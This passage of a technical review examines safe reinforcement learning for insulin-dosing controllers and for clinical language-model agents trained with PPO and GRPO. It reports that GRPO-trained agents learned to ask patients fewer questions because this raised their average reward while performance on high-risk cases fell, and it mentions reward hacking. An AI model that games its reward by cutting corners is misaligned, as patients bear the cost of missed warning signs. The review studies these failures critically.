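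Some of the headline figures overstate the shield's benefit. The abstract's gain of 13–14 points for PPO-Lagrangian and CPO applies only to type 2 diabetes with a pump. For type 1, Kwon and colleagues report an average gain of 6.08 points across algorithms, but the eight gains in their table average 4.5. The higher figure matches the table only if CUP and PCPO, the two algorithms that the shield didn't help, are left out.

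The rise in variability without a pump probably comes from rescue snacks, which push glucose up sharply. Kwon and colleagues regard it as a trade-off for preventing lows. The rate of low-glucose events fell from 17.4% to 9.4%, which supports their view, but the rate of high-glucose events rose from 0.3% to 1.8%. A patient would also have more glucose swings and more unplanned eating.

Patients don't always follow advice, so the researchers repeated the test with patients who accepted only some of the recommendations. With the shield, PPO-Lagrangian kept patients in range 84.4% of the time when they accepted every recommendation, 81.9% when they accepted three-quarters and 80.7% when they accepted half. The shield added about 5 percentage points at each level of compliance. These figures are slightly optimistic because, for each row of their table, the researchers reported whichever penalty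 gave the highest time in range.

### What the safety theorem requires

The theorem concerns hypoglycaemia. Let $\varepsilon$ be the shield's margin above the danger level of 70 mg/dL. The shield uses a threshold of 80, so $\varepsilon = 10$. Suppose that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the forecast never exceeds the patient's true glucose by more than $\varepsilon$ at any point in the forecast period. Then any action the shield permits satisfies

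$$\Pr\Big(\min_{\tau} \text{glucose}_\tau \ge 70\Big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The proof is that if the forecast stays at or above 80 and exceeds the true value by at most 10, the true value stays at or above 70.

Safety with new patients depends on the forecaster's accuracy. Kwon and colleagues set the margin to about twice the forecaster's typical error of 4.4 mg/dL, measured on five days of held-out data. In a later test on unseen patients, the average error was much larger, ranging from 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes and a pump to 30 mg/dL for children with type 1. They don't explain the difference. One possible explanation is that the five days came from patients whose earlier data the forecaster had trained on.

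If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, we can estimate the probability that a forecast is more than 10 mg/dL too high at a given moment.

| Forecast test | Reported error, mg/dL | Chance of being more than 10 too high |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out days | 4.4 (root mean square) | 1% |
| Unseen adults, type 2 with pump | 8.1 (mean absolute) | 16% |
| Unseen children, type 1 | 30.0 (mean absolute) | 40% |

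The theorem needs the forecast to be good enough at every moment of the period, so the true $\alpha$ would be even higher. For children with type 1 diabetes, the guarantee is nearly worthless. Fitting the mixing weights to the patient cut the error by only 1% to 10%. The forecaster also receives the time and size of the next scheduled meal, up to three hours ahead. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasts would be worse if a patient ate without warning.

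The proof also has a logical gap. It limits how often a dose is both permitted and unsafe, which is useful, but with $\alpha = 0.01$ it doesn't show that 99% of permitted doses are safe. Suppose 100 proposed doses would each take glucose down to 65, and the forecaster is at least 15 too high in one case out of 100, which meets the theorem's assumption. The shield blocks 99 of the doses and permits the one whose forecast is too high, so the only permitted dose is unsafe.

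The shield Kwon and colleagues used also differs from the one in the theorem because it discourages flagged actions without forbidding them. In the earlier example with a penalty of 5, a patient who was in that situation once a day would still get the flagged dose three or four times a year.

The simulator itself rejects any insulin below 70 mg/dL, so the pause between 60 and 80 leaves patients exposed only from 70 to 80, where only the rule against larger doses applies. A hospital that moved the shield to a pump without the simulator's built-in checks would lose the protection below 70.

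The shield can also make doses it never checks more likely. It forecasts only the policy's most likely doses, and the published rules penalise only the pairs it flags. If it flags every pair it checks, and the unchecked pairs have a combined probability of 0.1%, a penalty of 10 on all the others raises that probability to 96%. Read literally, the rules would flag every checked pair whenever glucose is already above the upper threshold, because each forecast starts there. The rule against larger doses also stops applying above 180. The code may handle this case separately, but a developer should check.

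A wider margin would allow for the forecast errors. *Conformal prediction* sets the margin from the forecaster's past errors. If the margin is the 95th smallest of 99 past errors, the next error should fall within it 95% of the time, provided it comes from the same source as the others. A new patient breaks that condition, so Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues use an adaptive version that keeps adjusting the margin. Under the bell-curve assumption, children with type 1 diabetes would need a margin of about 62 mg/dL. The shield would then reject any dose forecast to bring glucose below 132 mg/dL, which leaves little room to treat moderately high glucose.

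Liu, Zhang and Zhou also use conformal margins in TSODE, which forecasts glucose over the next 30 minutes. If a dose fails the safety test, TSODE searches for the largest smaller dose that passes. The test allows a total error rate of 2%, yet the two adults used in training spent 9.1% and 7.6% of the time below 70 mg/dL, about twice the clinical limit of 4%. Both can be true because insulin keeps working long after the 30-minute forecast ends. The controller also skips the forecast test when glucose is high and rising, which is when it is most likely to give a large dose.

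### When fixed rules do worse, and when they do better

Kwon and colleagues compared their shield with a simpler one that makes no forecasts. The simpler shield forces a snack and blocks insulin when glucose is below 70 mg/dL. It forces a dose of insulin when glucose is above 250, unless at least 2 units are still active. It also blocks insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling.

| PPO-Lagrangian, type 1 | Time in range | Risk index | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events |
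|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 78.7% | 5.49 | 13.3% | 2.0% |
| Fixed rules | 73.2% | 9.35 | 3.5% | 14.2% |
| Predictive shield | 85.8% | 3.90 | 4.0% | 2.4% |

The shield's fixed rules can set off a cycle. A forced insulin dose overshoots and causes low glucose, the low glucose triggers a forced snack, and the snack raises glucose again. PPO-Lagrangian had a higher risk index with the shield than without it.

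But the fixed rules were the best protection against low glucose, which is the more urgent danger. With CPO, they cut the rate of low-glucose events from 12.4% to 1.8%, while the predictive shield cut it only to 5.5%. The fixed rules also need much less computation. The predictive shield made PPO-Lagrangian's test runs about 41 times slower, although that matters less when decisions are five minutes apart.

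Commercial pumps that suspend insulin don't force doses or meals, so the cycle may be less of a problem in practice. The review *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps to automatically tune the basal* describes a 42-night randomised trial of such a system, which stopped the pump when it predicted a low, in 127 people. Among adolescents and adults, 21% of nights included a reading below 60 mg/dL, compared with 33% in the control group. Morning readings above 180 mg/dL were more common, at 27% compared with 21%, but there were no serious adverse events. The trial didn't involve reinforcement learning, but it is evidence from real patients that a forecast-based filter can prevent lows with a tolerable increase in high morning readings.

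No shield in the benchmark could make a bad policy perform well. PCPO's time in range for type 1 diabetes was about 35% with or without the predictive shield. The shield chooses mainly among doses that the policy already favours, and a fixed penalty isn't enough to rule out a dose that the policy almost always gives. If a policy gives a flagged dose 99.9% of the time, a penalty of 5 only reduces that to 87%. Kwon and colleagues suggest that fixed rules may work better with weak policies such as PCPO and CUP. Their detailed results show this in only one of six cases, PCPO for type 2 diabetes without a pump, where time in range was still only 47%.

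### Masking doses and rolling back updates

*Action masking* builds the filter into PPO's training. *Safety-Aware Deep-RL for Automated Insulin Delivery* (Lops, Manfredi and colleagues, 2025) uses a version called Maskable PPO. When glucose is below 90 mg/dL, the only valid dose is zero. When it is above 160 mg/dL, only the largest few doses are valid. Invalid doses get a probability of zero, and the policy learns only from valid ones. Masking is stricter than a penalty, and the agent doesn't have to overdose patients with falling glucose thousands of times to learn not to.

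| Average time in range | Children | Adolescents | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maskable PPO | 54.4% | 96.9% | 96.4% |
| Standard PPO | 38.5% | 87.4% | 92.7% |
| PPO with memory | 37.7% | 68.3% | 95.6% |

The mask helped every group, but children still spent almost half their time out of range, with an average glucose of 189 mg/dL. In adults, PPO with memory had a slightly lower risk index (1.38) than Maskable PPO (1.55).

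The upper rule looks risky because it depends only on current glucose. A patient whose glucose is 170 and falling fast after a recent dose must still receive another large one, so the mask enforces insulin stacking. Lops, Manfredi and colleagues (2025) nevertheless report in *A Safety Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning Technique for Automated Insulin Delivery* that adolescents and adults received less insulin per day than under standard PPO, so the problem may have been rare in their simulations. They appear to have trained a separate model for each patient, so the results don't show how the mask would work for someone new. A fixed threshold can't degrade when the patient changes, but it also can't provide extra caution for someone unusually sensitive to insulin.

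*A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* describes a related design that combines guidance during training with a correction to the final dose. The controller uses only the past hour of glucose readings, so the patient doesn't have to count carbohydrates, but those readings provide little evidence about how that patient responds to insulin.

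Safe Rollback Policy Optimization applies its safeguard to the training process instead of to individual doses. According to *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning-based Artificial Pancreas Systems*, the algorithm adds a second optimisation step to PPO and monitors time in range after each update. If an update makes control less safe, the algorithm returns to the most recent safe policy, which lets it recover from the collapses that PPO's clipping fails to prevent.

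With rollback, the share of simulated days ending in failure fell from 2.79% under PPO to 0.38% in adults, and from 4.93% to 1.42% in adolescents. The PPO figures are identical to those in Hettiarachchi and colleagues' study, which suggests that the two studies used the same benchmark. If so, rollback matched conventional dosing in adults, but in adolescents it did hardly better than G2P2C, the PPO variant that predicts glucose, and failed more often than conventional dosing.

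Rollback happens only after a bad policy has dosed someone, which is harmless in a simulator but can hurt a patient on a ward. Time in range may also miss the most important failures. At PPO's failure rate in adults, about three-quarters of ten-day checks would contain no failure, so a dangerous update could pass. And if all the checks use the training patient, the algorithm will keep a policy that is safe for that patient even if it is dangerous for others.

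## Do these problems carry over to language models that make clinical decisions?

Several of these problems carry over. In simulated consultations, reinforcement learning has raised language models' average scores, but the models also asked patients fewer questions and did worse on dangerous cases. In a benchmark of general-practice decisions, adding a safety multiplier still left most necessary referrals unmade. Other problems take a different form because the usual training method for these models has no critic.

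### PPO with tokens as actions

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) describes this in reinforcement learning terms. The model is the policy, each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. In a consultation, the patient's replies and test results are also part of the state.

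The model usually receives one reward, when the answer or consultation is complete. The reward can come from a second network that has learned which answers people prefer, or from a rule, such as a program that compares the final diagnosis with the patient's record. A rule is less likely than a network to reward confident wording, but it scores only what it was written to check, such as the final diagnosis.

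Designers often add a KL penalty towards the starting model:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the complete answer, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty discourages the slow drift that clipping permits, as the penalties for leaving the base policy did in the glucose experiments.

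### GRPO: a group of answers instead of a critic

PPO needs a critic that can predict the final reward from a half-written answer, and for a large model that means training another large network. *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) does without one. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its distance from the group's average reward, in standard deviations:

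$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio and applies it to each token.

Suppose a patient needs a specialist, and the model runs four simulated consultations. In one it refers the patient and gets a reward of 1. In the other three it treats the patient itself and gets 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantages are +1.73 for the referral and −0.58 for each of the others.

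GRPO gives every token in a consultation the same advantage. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026) notes this for an agent that searches health records. If the successful consultation included a pointless question, GRPO reinforces the question as strongly as the referral. A good critic could distinguish the two, because the reward it predicts would rise at the referral but not at the question.

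Rare events are also a problem when rewards are compared within a group. If the model refers this kind of patient once in 100 attempts, about 96% of groups of four contain no referral. All four rewards are then equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that patient.

In GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation can hide how bad an error is. Rewards of 0, 0, 0 and −1 give the same advantages as 0, 0, 0 and −100. A designer might set the penalty for a fatal error at 100 times the penalty for a wasted test, but if the two errors occur in separate groups like these, GRPO penalises them equally. Reward clipping did something similar in PPO. Some variants of GRPO leave out the division.

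### Adding a cost limit

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adds learned multipliers to GRPO and shows that the order in which rewards and costs are combined and standardised matters. The obvious approach subtracts the weighted costs from the reward and then standardises the result, which gives more influence to terms that vary more. If the reward has a standard deviation of 2.5 within a group and the safety cost has one of 0.43, then with equal weights the reward has almost six times as much influence as the cost. Changing one multiplier also changes the shared standard deviation, and therefore the effective weight of every other term.

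Their version standardises the reward and each cost separately, then combines them:

$$\hat A_i = Z_{R,i} - \sum_k \lambda_k\, Z_{C_k,i}$$

$Z$ stands for a standardised value and $\lambda_k$ is the multiplier for cost $k$. Girgis and colleagues also scale the weights so that they add up to 1. In a small grid world with lava, this version let both costs rise towards their 1% limits, as intended. The obvious approach kept both costs close to zero, even though its multipliers were small.

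They also compared constrained GRPO with PPO-Lagrangian on simulated driving, where the target was to meet each safety rule in 99% of scenes. Constrained GRPO saved computation by dropping the critic, but it was worse at avoiding collisions. It avoided causing a collision 95.7% of the time in ordinary scenes and 85.3% in harder ones, compared with 98.6% and 89.5% for PPO-Lagrangian. It stayed on the road more often and made more progress, so the overall scores were similar.

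Separate standardisation doesn't help when every answer in a group breaks the limit. The standardised cost is then zero for all of them, so a larger multiplier has no effect.

### GPAgentBench-2K

*GPAgentBench-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested constrained GRPO on general-practice decisions, using 2,428 cases built from real consultations that two senior physicians had checked. In each case, another language model plays the patient, who may be impatient, confused or forgetful. The agent has ten turns, in which it can ask a question, examine the patient, order a test, diagnose, treat or refer. It must diagnose before it can treat, and treating or referring ends the consultation.

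A correct diagnosis earns 5 points and a good treatment plan up to 3. There are two costs, each with its own multiplier. The safety cost is 1 if the agent treats a patient who needs a referral or refers one whom a general practitioner could manage, and its limit is zero. The other is spending on tests, limited to the equivalent of $100 per consultation. Chen and colleagues capped the safety multiplier at 6 because they expected it to grow large enough to destabilise training.

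They trained Qwen2.5, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters, and tested it on 485 other cases. The comparison method, ordinary GRPO, combined everything into one reward.

| Result | Before training | GRPO | Constrained GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 40.4% | 48.5% | 52.2% |
| Missed referrals, among 201 patients who needed one | 89.6% | 83.6% | 82.1% |
| Needless referrals, among 284 patients who didn't | 21.1% | 28.5% | 26.1% |
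| Average spending on tests | $445 | $438 | $435 |

Constrained GRPO looks better than ordinary GRPO on every row, but it missed only three fewer referrals, which could easily be chance. Compared with the untrained model, it missed about 15 fewer referrals and made about 14 more needless ones, so the total of these two errors went from 240 to 239. The model had learned to refer more often, but not to pick the right patients. By the paper's definitions, it still referred a larger share of the patients who didn't need it (26%) than of those who did (at most 18%).

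The design of the constraint explains some of this. Chen and colleagues describe missed referrals as the graver error, but their safety cost counts both errors equally, so replacing a missed referral with the other error doesn't reduce it. Giving each error its own cost and limit would fix that. Because the limit is zero and the cost is never negative, the multiplier can never fall, and it becomes a fixed penalty once it reaches 6.

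The empty-group problem probably matters here too. The untrained model referred at most 10.4% of the patients who needed a referral. Even if every such patient had a 10.4% chance of being referred, about 42% of groups of eight would contain no referral, and the share would be higher if the chance varied between patients.

The $100 spending limit failed more clearly. Average spending hardly changed and ended at more than four times the limit, perhaps because the limit's multiplier rose too slowly.

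Chen and colleagues say that the method gives no formal guarantee and that the result "remains far from clinically acceptable safety". A stronger base model might do better, but size alone doesn't seem to be enough. In their main comparison of 16 models without further training, Claude Opus 4.7 had the most correct diagnoses, at 70.0%, but missed 67.2% of referrals. A medical model missed the fewest referrals, at 39.3%, but also referred 60.2% of the patients it could have managed.

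### Better average scores from fewer questions

A doctor has to decide when to stop asking questions, and a model rewarded only for its final decision can learn to stop too soon. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a small medical model with GRPO on three simulated tasks: approving medication refills, diagnosing chest or abdominal pain, and adjusting anticoagulant treatment. The reward was a score for the model's final action, minus 0.03 for each question it asked.

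| Task and model | Average score | Score on high-risk cases | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, before training | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Diagnosis, after GRPO | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
| Refills, after learning from examples | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| Refills, after GRPO as well | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |

The best strategy for diagnosis asks about 3.9 questions. The test set had only two high-risk diagnostic cases and seven high-risk refills, so the third column is weak evidence on its own. The fall in questions is clearer, and arithmetic shows why GRPO would favour it. Suppose a question raises the score by 0.5 in the 2 cases out of 60 that are high-risk and changes nothing in the rest. Its average benefit is 0.017, less than the 0.03 penalty for asking it, so the model scores higher on average by never asking. A cost limit that holds only on average has the same weakness.

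Murphy and Saenz then gave the model extra credit during training for questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. In 67% of moderate-risk diagnostic cases, at least one of 12 attempts was near-optimal, compared with 38% under ordinary GRPO. But the weight on this credit needs tuning, much like a fixed safety penalty. In the anticoagulant task, where the best strategy uses about 2.8 questions per case, a weight of 0.03 led to 1.2, 0.1 led to 2.7, and 0.2 led to 4.1.

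Reinforcement learning also failed to make up for missing training examples. After Murphy and Saenz removed 70% of the high-risk examples, the model still produced a near-optimal consultation at least once in 12 tries for all 14 high-risk test cases. After GRPO with the extra credit, it did so for only two, although its average score on the 14 cases improved.

Other clinical agents have similar incentives. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025) gives its agent a reward of 1 for the right diagnosis and 0.1 for staying within the turn limit. In *ClinVerse* (2026), GRPO improved diagnosis while the agent collected less information from patients. The agent seemed to rely more on examinations instead, so this isn't necessarily harmful.

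The best counterexample is Google's *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026). It also uses GRPO, but its reward covers the completeness of screening, the management plan and communication as well as the diagnosis, and penalizes safety errors. Some of the simulated patients are deliberately difficult. With these patients, training reduced missed warning signs by 31% and raised diagnostic accuracy from 81% to 88%. Clinicians who didn't know which model was which preferred the trained model's information gathering in 90.7% of 97 cases.

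GRPO therefore doesn't force a model to cut corners. The broader reward is a plausible reason for the better result, but Liévin and colleagues also started from a much stronger model and used 57,000 cases, so the comparison can't isolate the reward's effect. They say the agent still needs testing with real patients.

### When the answers narrow

Entropy collapse also affects language models. According to Petrenko and colleagues, rewarding a token that is already likely narrows the model's choices, while rewarding an unlikely one widens them. A capable model already assigns high probability to many of the right tokens, so training mostly narrows its choices. Taking several update steps on the same batch increases the narrowing. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models with lower entropy gave less varied answers and that their confidence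 was a poorer guide to their accuracy.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) showed that PPO's two clip bounds push entropy in opposite directions. The upper bound mostly holds back rare tokens, as it did rare doses, which lowers entropy. A token at 90% can never reach this bound, because going from 90% to 100% is a rise of only 11%. The lower bound stops training from pushing a bad token's probability down further once it has fallen by 20%, which preserves rare alternatives and raises entropy.

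A designer can use this by raising only the upper bound. With a bound of 0.28 instead of 0.2, a token's probability could rise from 1% to over 50% in 16 batches instead of 22. Park and colleagues' proof covers simplified updates and assumes that a few tokens hold most of the probability, as they usually do in a pretrained model. Their experiments were on mathematics.

Petrenko and colleagues found that a common 16-bit number format rounds probabilities in a way that makes the computed ratios too large on average. As a result, good tokens hit the upper bound early, and entropy falls faster than the designer would expect from the settings.

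Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that the plain policy gradient, on which PPO and GRPO build, can make the best answer rarer even while the average reward rises. In a small example, a model gives the best diagnosis (reward 1) 17% of the time, a slightly worse one (reward 0.9) 50% of the time, and each of 33 wrong ones (reward 0) 1% of the time. After one exact gradient step of size 1, the second-best diagnosis rises to 53.0% and the best falls to 16.7%, even though the average reward rises from 0.62 to 0.64. In Huang and colleagues' construction, the best answer becomes so rare that training stalls for a very long time.

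A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent this, because it has to be weak enough to let the model improve. Resetting the penalty's reference to the latest model helps, and the health-record agent does so after every epoch. But repeated resets remove the limit on total drift, which was the penalty's main protection against reward hacking. A medical team would have to decide which risk is worse.

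Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and coding, so applying it to diagnosis is an inference. If most patients with chest pain in the training cases have a strained muscle, the model might come to propose a blood clot in the lung so rarely that no group of sampled answers includes it. It would then get no further evidence for that diagnosis. In *MedAction*, Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that language models often hold on to their first diagnosis despite contradictory evidence. But the researchers attribute this to poor interpretation of test results, so it isn't evidence that entropy collapse narrows the range of diagnoses a model considers.

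Low entropy doesn't always mean a narrow diagnosis, though. A model with almost no entropy could still list the same five possible diseases every time. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trained models to give several diagnoses in one answer. These models gave an average of 0.79 correct diagnoses per case, compared with 0.62 for ordinary training, but their first choice was right less often (42% compared with 50%). Developers should therefore check which diagnoses the model still includes in its answers, as well as its entropy.

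### Failures that remain untested in clinical models

GPAgentBench-2K can't show whether a safety multiplier oscillates in a clinical language model, because its multiplier can only rise. It also doesn't compare constrained GRPO with PPO-Lagrangian, so it's unknown how much a cost critic helps in clinical consultations.

Differences between training runs are nearly as unclear. Chen and colleagues' error bars show variation between test patients, not between seeds. Murphy and Saenz used three seeds for their main diagnostic comparison and one for everything else. None of these clinical studies reports whether the network's internal features collapsed, as they did in small game-playing agents. Large pretrained models may be less vulnerable to this collapse, but that is a guess.

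A clinical model trained in one setting can perform poorly in another. DoctorAgent-RL was trained with GRPO in an environment where it could only ask questions or diagnose. On GPAgentBench-2K, it repeated questions in 37% of its turns and chose correctly between treatment and referral in only 15.7% of cases, compared with 47.4% for the general-purpose model it was built on.
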